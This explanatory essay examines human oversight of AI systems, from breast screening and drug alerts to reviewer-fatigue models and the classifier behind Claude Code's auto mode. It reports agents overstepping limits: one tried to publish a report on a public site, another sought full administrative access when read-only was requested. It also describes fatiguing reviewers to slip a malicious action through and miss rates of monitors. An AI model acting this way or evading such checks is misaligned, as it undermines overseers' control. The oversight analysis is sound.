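Breast screening is another area where human supervision has held up at scale. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises results from Denmark's national programme, where radiologists working with AI found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, up from 7.0. False alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screenings, and the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same number for further tests. Neither study assigned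 women at random, so other differences may explain part of the improvement, but both cover routine screening on a large scale.

Some failures also go unreported because nobody notices them. The full extent of Michigan's false findings emerged only because the agency reviewed its old cases. Errors in AI-written medical notes could go unnoticed in the same way. These tools record a consultation and draft the notes, which the clinician is supposed to check and correct. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check is a fragile safeguard.

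Clinicians often review the draft from memory after the patient has left, sometimes after several similar consultations. An invented symptom may stand out, but an omission or a slight change of meaning is harder to notice in a well-written note. For example, a treatment the doctor only mentioned as a possibility might appear as a decision. A colleague who reads the note later was not in the room and cannot tell. Hospitals also buy these tools to save time, which discourages slow checking.

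This reasoning agrees with what experiments have found about plausible errors, but Preston and colleagues do not report how often errors remain after a clinician approves the note. Evaluations that find mistakes in the drafts measure only the software's performance. To measure the oversight, researchers would have to compare approved notes with recordings of the consultations and count the errors that clinicians left in.

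## Which cases should go to a person, and how should the work be arranged?

Swedish radiologists had time to read every mammogram, while Cigna's doctors spent about a second on each claim. Organisations control much of this difference because they choose which cases people see, in what order and under what working conditions. Sending people more cases as a precaution can reduce the number of dangerous ones they catch.

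### When more review catches fewer dangerous cases

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who approves or blocks an AI agent's actions and tires along the way. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C cases. With each further case, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points, until it levels off at 20%. If ℓ is a case's place in the reviewer's queue, then:

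reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Suppose C is 25 and an agent proposes 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. The table shows what happens if all 100 go to the reviewer.

| Place in the queue | Cases | Average reliability | Cases × reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 25 | 100% | 25.0 |
| 26 to 65 | 40 | 59% | 23.6 |
| 66 to 100 | 35 | 20% | 7.0 |
| Total | 100 | 55.6% | 55.6 |

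Without a filter, the reviewer catches about 56% of the dangerous actions. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer only 40 actions, which include 90% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer's reliability is 100% for the first 25 and averages 84% for the other 15, so it averages 94% overall. The reviewer then catches 0.90 × 0.94, or about 85%, of all the dangerous actions. The filter lets a tenth of them through unseen, but a reviewer tired by checking every action would miss more.

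Selection helps only if the 40 cases include more than about 59% of all the dangerous actions. Below that, the share multiplied by 0.94 is less than 0.556. A random 40 would include 40% of the dangerous actions, so the filter has to do much better than chance.

The order of review also matters because, in this model, an extra case does harm only by pushing a dangerous one further back in the queue. If the reviewer took the 40 suspicious cases first and the other 60 afterwards, full review would catch about 88%, slightly more than selection. This sorting is possible for an insurer that holds its claims for a few hours, but not for a coding agent that asks for approval as it works.

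An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a filter that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A filter that sent 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until the attacker had added about 100, but it also failed when the attacker added enough.

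Turan used an assumed formula for reviewer fatigue instead of measuring it. The three "reviewers" who labelled actions to show how much judgments of risk differ were language models playing different personalities. The 125 actions were also deliberately difficult, and two-thirds needed approval or blocking. The best setting in the simulation sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, but that doesn't show what share a person should review in ordinary work.

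Evidence from real reviewers fits the curve poorly. The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study blocked only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, so they never had a fully reliable phase. The English mammogram readers showed no significant fall in detection over 200 cases. If reliability does not fall with load, reviewers catch the most errors when they see every case, and the main reason to send them fewer is cost. An organisation should measure its reviewers' hit rate at different loads before it assumes that less review is safer.

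### Taking the reviewer's fatigue into account

An ordinary filter treats a reviewer's first and ninetieth cases alike. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a method that also accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already handled.

FALCON learns by trial and error in simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. For each image, it chooses whether an AI program or a simulated person classifies it. It earns a reward when the final answer is right, and a penalty keeps the share of images sent to the person within a set budget. The simulated person improves briefly at the start of a session, then gets worse with each further image. FALCON therefore learns to send difficult images while the person is fresh and to rely more on the program later.

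FALCON was about 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method on four image collections, averaged over different budgets. On one collection, with methods trained for each fatigue pattern, the gain was 0.8 points when the person hardly tired and 5 points when they tired rapidly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from a study of real mammogram readers, whose performance fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON still performed better. But the reviewers were still simulated, and the method assumes that every case is equally tiring, so it would count a reviewer who had just spent an hour on one difficult claim as almost fresh.

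### What hospitals learned from medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software provides field evidence on overload. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, the software shows an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

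Like the approval rate for coding agents, this figure does not measure mistakes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, but pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. About half of the alerts were for combinations of two types of blood thinner. At another hospital, researchers judged 40% of medication alert overrides inappropriate, according to Healthcare Dive. Only five of the 44 studies in the review looked at what happened to patients.

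It is also unclear to what extent the number of alerts causes the overrides. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the number of patients or visits a year made no difference, and clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time.

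Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017) similarly found in *The effects of medication alerts on prescriber response in a pediatric hospital* that seeing more alerts in a day did not directly reduce prescribers' response to them. The number of alerts within a case and how often they repeat may therefore matter more than the day's total. Neither result directly tests Turan's curve, because accepting an alert is not the same as judging it correctly.

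Hospitals that cut alerts had mixed results. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after a medical centre in Baltimore turned off all alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity. The share of orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of those orders that clinicians cancelled in response rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%.

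The medical centre had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to other alerts. Among orders with a single alert, they accepted 7.7% of duplicate-drug alerts both before and after the change, but their acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. The number of orders they cancelled because of an interaction alert fell from 398 to 175. Some of the cancellations that no longer happened may have been useful, but the study did not measure harm to patients.

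A more selective approach did better. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* reports a randomised trial in which nine intensive care units switched, at different times, to showing alerts only for drug combinations judged high-risk in that setting. Staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the tailored alerts, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This is the strongest of these results because it comes from a randomised trial and measures which drugs patients received rather than how doctors responded to alerts.

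*Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules* describes a children's hospital where staff used a dashboard to find alert rules worth switching off. After the hospital switched them off, pharmacists overrode fewer alerts of a type it had left unchanged, and staff reported no serious safety events linked to the deactivated rules. Other changes at the hospital could explain the improvement. Overall, the evidence supports removing alerts that are irrelevant in a particular setting, but it gives little reason to expect that having fewer alerts will by itself make people more careful.

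### When reviewers choose their own cases

Overseers who have too much to check will select cases themselves if nobody does it for them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating.

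Overseers in the workshops preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades, and both are sensible ways to choose what to check. However, some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are unlikely to be the ones that most need a person. The workshops explored what overseers wanted and did not measure which approach caught more errors.

Users of Claude Code also choose which commands to review, by writing rules that let others run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, so they reduced the number of prompts without separating safe commands from dangerous ones. An organisation that wants a better selection has to design it, and check a random sample of the cases that aren't sent to a person.

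### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

A coding agent can present its whole plan for approval before it starts. The user then makes one decision about work that might otherwise produce dozens of prompts, and can judge whether the steps make sense together. If each prompt takes 20 seconds to read, 50 prompts take about 17 minutes, so even a careful five-minute reading of the plan would save time.

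Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but the figures come from ordinary use, not an experiment. Users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they noticed a danger. A better test would plant a harmful step in some plans and count how many users object, as Anthropic did with single commands.

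The main weakness of plan review is that the agent may depart from the plan. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Automated checks stopped both actions, but a person reviewing a plan to "upload the report" or "set up billing access" would have had no reason to object to it.

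*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that developers nevertheless tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. Plan review therefore also needs a separate check before consequential steps and a review of each finished unit of work as a whole, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who record their own answer before they see the AI's cannot simply adopt it. Keeping both answers also lets the organisation track how often reviewers disagree with the system and which of them turns out to be right. The Swedish radiologists did something similar when they read each mammogram before switching on the program's marks.

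Family doctors in the Spanish study gave the same wrong answers as the AI assistant less often, by 17 percentage points, when they could not see its wrong suggestions, though chance could explain the difference. Having doctors judge each case before seeing the suggestion might reduce these errors by less, because they could still change a correct answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. But they would still get the help of correct suggestions, which they would lose if the suggestions stayed hidden.

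The drawback is that the person has to do the work as well as check it. This may be acceptable for a scan that takes a radiologist two or three minutes, but writing 500 lines of code would cancel most of the benefit of using an agent. Before reading the code, a programmer could instead list the situations it must handle. Listing refunds, for example, might have helped more programmers find the silent defect in the billing task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so some reviewers will probably try to avoid this step.

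### Showing evidence or explanations

A reviewer can check an output more easily with the relevant facts at hand. These are separate from the system's own explanation of its answer. If the system overlooked a recent kidney test, for example, its explanation might not mention the kidneys at all, but the test can still show the reviewer that a dose is dangerous.

The evidence for either remedy is modest. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' estimates only slightly closer to those of specialists. In the experiment with advice based on several types of data, more informative displays helped people follow good advice but did not detectably help them reject bad advice.

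Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should. They cite research in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. When screen space is limited, an organisation should therefore prioritise information that a reviewer can check independently, such as a blood test result, the original document or the exact change to a file. Each extra item also takes time to read, so the display should leave out those that rarely change a decision.

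### Seeded errors with feedback

Seeded errors can improve reviewers' performance as well as measure their hit rate. They give reviewers practice with mistakes they would otherwise rarely see, and reviewers can find out immediately what they missed. They also make errors more common, which should counter the low-prevalence effect.

Suppose the insurer adds 421 known errors to its 10,000 daily decisions, 100 of which are already wrong. This raises the base rate from 1% to 5%. By the earlier formula, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tries to make as many correct judgments as possible would then catch about 32% of real errors instead of 10%. False alarms would rise from about 5 a day to about 66, and the insurer would need 87 reviewers instead of 84. These figures assume that reviewers adjust to the higher base rate as much as the formula predicts, but people often adjust less.

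In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after they learned which of their solutions had failed. This offers some support for feedback, though practice may also have helped. When people search for rare targets, however, feedback after every answer may make them stricter about what they count as a target. Telling reviewers only about the seeded errors they missed might avoid this problem.

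Seeded errors must not cause real harm. Anthropic's study shows a safe way to use them with agents, by changing only the command text that testers saw. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that a missed seeded error could prompt a break, a change of task or more training. But they acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming to score well on the measure. If managers punish reviewers for poor results, reviewers will have a reason to learn what seeded errors look like and stop searching for other kinds.

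### Breaks, rotation and shared shifts

Mackworth found that a half-hour break fully restored performance on the clock test. Turan's model doesn't include recovery, but it shows how much sharing the work could help if people tired as quickly as it assumes. In the model, one reviewer handling all 100 cases catches 56% of the dangerous ones. Two reviewers handling 50 each catch 87%, and four handling 25 each catch them all. Sharing the cases takes no more staff time in total, provided that everyone has other useful work to do afterwards.

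These figures depend entirely on the assumed curve. Results from English breast screening suggest that experts who set their own pace gain much less from compulsory breaks. Breaks should matter most for people who watch a live feed, and will do little for someone who approves prompts without reading them even in the first minute.

Someone who takes over a coding agent halfway through a long task has to learn what it has done and why, while the next reviewer of insurance claims can just open a new file. Changing reviewers between tasks avoids most of this extra work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend rotating people between work with AI and the same work without it, to prevent fatigue and too much reliance on the system.

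### Regular practice without AI

Overseers who still do the underlying work have a better chance of noticing an error and taking over when a system fails. The colonoscopy studies are the closest evidence, but they did not compare doctors who regularly practised without AI with those who did not. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days, yet their unaided results got worse, so occasional unaided work may not prevent a decline.

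Practice without AI on real patients could deprive them of a useful tool, since AI support raised the hit rate in the Swedish screening trial. Practice on old cases with known outcomes avoids this problem and lets people learn from their mistakes. If each of the insurer's reviewers spent one of 30 productive hours a week on such cases, it would need 87 reviewers instead of 84. The insurer should regularly test its reviewers without AI to see whether the practice preserves enough skill to justify three more salaries.

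### A checklist for organisations

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi sort their proposed measures into six groups. They drew the list from existing research but did not test it, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a set of proven remedies. The table shows some of the most relevant evidence for each group and whether it comes from people working with AI agents.

| Group | Examples | Relevant evidence | From work with AI agents? |
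|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Judging first; answering a question before approving; checking consequential steps | Doctors shared fewer of an AI's errors when its suggestions were hidden, but chance could explain this | No |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do alone; reviewing plans or finished batches; automatic pre-checks | Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts | Yes, but only usage data |
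| Behavioural monitoring | Seeded errors; tracking review times and overrides; audits | Testers blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Yes, as a measurement and not as a remedy |
| Training and exercises | Practice without AI; learning to evaluate outputs; recognising one's own fatigue | Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill after using AI | No |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks; rotation; shared shifts | A break restored performance on Mackworth's clock test | No |
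| Role design | Choosing qualified overseers; keeping them independent; rewarding careful work | Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17% | Yes, for expertise only |

Most of these measures take up the attention they are meant to protect. A question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" may make a reviewer think before deleting a database, but asking it before every routine command would add another prompt to click through. The insurer could ask reviewers to judge first only on its largest claims and a small random sample. Breaks, audits and changes in what managers reward add nothing to the screen and do not rely on tired reviewers noticing that their judgment is slipping.

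## Can automated checkers take over part of the work?

Fatigue matters less if routine cases never reach human reviewers. An automated checker is a program that examines an AI system's outputs or actions and decides which can go ahead. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a checker that reviews the agent's actions before they run. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, and Anthropic has published the mode's design and test results.

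### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each action through a fixed sequence of checks, according to Anthropic's documentation. It first applies any rules the user or organisation has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then approves most actions that only read information and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action before it runs.

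The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic says the explanations might otherwise lead the classifier to a bad decision, or an attacker could hide instructions in a web page. In tests, the classifier did worse when it also received this material. When it received only the commands, it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. But without the removed material, the classifier may be unable to tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it.

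By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, changing production systems, sending sensitive data outside the organisation and merging code that no person has approved. Users can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action. For example, telling the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

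After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer prompts again. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action does not run, but the agent continues with other work. An action also does not run if the classifier fails to give a verdict.

The classifier first runs a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower second stage that rechecks only what the filter flagged. The table shows an early version's results in Anthropic's tests.

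| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms per 10,000 actions, but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions missed. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

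The classifier would greatly reduce how much people have to review. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones. A person who spent 20 seconds on each blocked action would need 16 minutes, compared with 56 hours to read all 10,000. That person could correct the false alarms but would never see the two dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

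### Anthropic's results

In the permission-prompt study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. Its block rate also did not change with session length, so it showed no sign of approval fatigue.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

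These percentages do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the auto mode ones. About six sessions would then be harmful under manual approval and seven under auto mode, even though the percentage is lower for auto mode. Anthropic did not publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

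Users also chose their mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an account of three business customers published by Anthropic, an engineer at Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each action on production systems by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions would have more chances for serious damage than auto mode sessions. The grading is also uncertain, because the model that did it may overlook the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

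An outside test gives better evidence that the classifier can improve. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is slightly too low as an estimate for new attacks because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Applying the results on unseen attacks to a 12% miss rate gives about 8%. The attacks were also deliberately malicious, so neither figure is the miss rate in everyday use.

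Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest models without auto mode's protection, so the checker had little room to lower the success rate.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also designed the tester study and commissioned or collaborated on the outside tests. Modest changes to the study's design could not erase a gap as large as the one between 89% and 13.6%, but the gap does not show that the classifier is better than an engineer who reads every command.

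### What does a person add?

Anthropic also reported that, on the same commands in the tester study, the classifier blocked 800 that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

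Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier to recognise as dangerous. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the classifier's misses were not concentrated late in sessions.

If the two checks failed independently, multiplying their miss rates (11.0% and 86.4%) would give the share of commands that got past both, which is 9.5%, or about 100 commands. In fact, 110 did. The difference is small here because the testers missed so much, but it could matter more with better reviewers. Suppose a careful engineer catches 80% of all dangerous commands. Multiplication then gives 22 commands in every 1,000 getting past both checks. But if the engineer's catch rate fell on the commands the classifier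 missed, in the same proportion as the testers' did, the true number would be about 77.

How the two checks are combined matters even more. If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If testers could overrule the classifier's blocks and had answered as they did in the study, the two checks would have stopped only 137. A warning from the classifier might have made the testers read more carefully, but Anthropic did not test this.

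### When people and AI do worse together

Many experiments suggest that giving a person the final say often makes decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

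On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so the average combination failed the synergy standard. The results varied widely, and the table shows two differences that help explain why.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations |
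|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |

Few experiments tested creative tasks, so the gain for them could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

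Approving an agent's commands is more like the fake-review task than the bird task, because it is a choice between fixed options and the classifier did far better than the testers. This is a reason not to let users casually overrule the classifier's blocks. But most of these experiments involved people doing a task with AI help, not assigned overseers looking for rare and serious errors. An average score can also hide an overseer's main contribution, since preventing one disaster may outweigh many small mistakes.

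Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with newer systems in a follow-up that combined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only the 171 of 1,955 results that also measured the AI alone. The problem has therefore persisted with better models, though the two reviews covered different tasks and do not show that it has grown.

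The follow-up qualifies the earlier result by finding that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. This association doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which the program sorted the examinations and radiologists read them.

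*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of automated work with limited human checking. AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the results, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Even if they found no errors in 30 papers, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%. The researchers describe this as a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

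### Who checks the checker?

An automated checker can fail without anyone noticing, so someone has to oversee it too. Some failures come from its settings. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, an organisation that writes its own list of absolute prohibitions without including the default entries removes the built-in rule against sending data outside. A user who tells Claude Code "don't push" may lose that protection if it later shortens the conversation to save space, so a written rule that forbids the action is safer.

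Other failures come from the classifier's judgment. Random samples seldom reveal errors this rare, so seeded errors work much better. An organisation can test the classifier on 1,000 known dangerous commands overnight, in a test environment, without using any reviewer's attention, and can repeat the test after every update.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that every checker needs another checker, endlessly. People can find out how often a checker is wrong without repeating all its decisions, though they have to keep inventing test cases to cover new kinds of attack.

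Independent scrutiny also takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken developers' arguments about their own systems. The review raised significant new concerns, but took six people about four person-months in total. Few organisations that use an automated checker could spare that much labour after each update, although one review could serve all customers of the same product.

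### Shared blind spots

A second AI model adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

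To see what this could mean for checking, suppose two checkers each miss a share m of dangerous actions, and their misses have a correlation of r. The share that gets past both is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 11% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, 1.2% of dangerous actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.1%, and with 0.77 it is 8.7%, not much better than using one checker. Errors in forecasting may be more alike than errors in recognising dangerous commands, so these figures are only an illustration.

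The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A checker from a different company may therefore be less independent than it seems. Language models can also favour outputs like their own. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to assess reviews by Claude models, acknowledges this risk.

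Auto mode is similar, since its default classifier is a Claude model that checks a Claude agent. Removing the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier, but does not help if both misjudge the same command or lack the same fact. In the earlier example of a folder that another team's program reads every night, the agent, the classifier and the user could all agree that the folder is safe to delete.

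Checkers for agents must also keep up with the systems they monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Permission and responsibility

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

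This is partly a technical weakness that better models may reduce. But even a perfect classifier could only work out what someone had authorised, not decide for the organisation that deleting a customer's data was an acceptable risk. Someone with authority over the data has to make that decision, and the classifier can then enforce it.

Responsibility also stays with people. A classifier cannot replace the overseers that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, however, users can hardly be responsible for a command that they never saw and had no reason to expect, though they can be responsible for choosing auto mode for that work. The people who set the mode's limits and monitor its results are responsible for doing so properly, which makes their work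 systemic oversight.

### The work that remains

People still have to tell the checker which systems to trust, which actions to forbid and which to send to a person, and they have to test these instructions too. A rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push" does not catch the same operation written slightly differently, so an organisation may wrongly believe that a person approves every push.

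Customers have also kept some decisions for themselves. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding still reads each review of a colleague's code before Claude sends it. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. Human review makes sense for these actions because they are few and their consequences may be hard to undo.

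How much human review is still needed depends on the task. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, and many of those needed little human attention because the agent found another route. In the clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues, 30% to 39% of cases still had to go to a clinician to meet even a modest reliability target. A wrong medical conclusion can look just like a right one, so it can be harder to catch than a dangerous command, which often has recognisable features.

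Auto mode also checks only whether an action is dangerous, not whether the work is good. The billing code that ignored refunds would pass because it was an ordinary edit to a project file, and such edits do not normally reach the classifier. The Nuro engineer once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. Because of the classifier, he did not have to answer prompts all night, but he still had to check whether the code was correct.

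## What should be required when people cannot review everything?

Automated checkers reduce how much people have to review, but lawmakers still have to decide what to require of an organisation that cannot review everything. Most have required a person to oversee the system without asking whether anyone could do it well. Ben Green argues that such a requirement can make matters worse.

### Green's argument

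Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on software that helps governments make decisions, for example about bail or welfare. His argument has three steps:

1. The policies permit such software as long as a person oversees its decisions. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress officials' discretion to depart from the software's advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.
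2. People cannot reliably do what these policies assume.
3. The requirement therefore makes flawed software look safe, and agencies adopt systems they should have improved or rejected.

Green cites evidence that people both follow bad advice and reject good advice. When police in London used live facial recognition, they judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

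Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores offenders' risk, when passing sentence. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores and relied on judges' discretion to correct them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

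Green's claim that people cannot oversee software applies only to a person's judgment at the moment of each decision, so his evidence doesn't count against systemic oversight. Even on individual decisions, radiologists in the Swedish screening trial worked well with a program. But we know this only because researchers tested the arrangement on more than 100,000 women, which is the kind of testing Green wants governments to do. His claim about false reassurance rests on individual examples, and he does not measure how often agencies adopt software that they would have rejected without an oversight requirement.

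### Blame for the nearest person

Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. According to Green, all three companies behind the system blamed the police officers, and the police chief called the investigation "sloppy". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

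The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites, calls an overseer with little control a "moral crumple zone". Such a person can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the organisation and the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

This doesn't excuse every overseer. The safety driver in Tempe could have braked, even though Uber had made the job harder by removing the second operator. Green would reduce but not abolish operators' accountability if their leaders could not reasonably have expected them to do the job. Sterz and colleagues set out conditions for moral responsibility that help to decide when an overseer should be excused.

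### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify high-stakes software before using it. He would prohibit some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the division of work between people and software should depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the software has performed in rigorous, open tests.

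| | Little individual judgment needed | Much individual judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software not trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Software trustworthy | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

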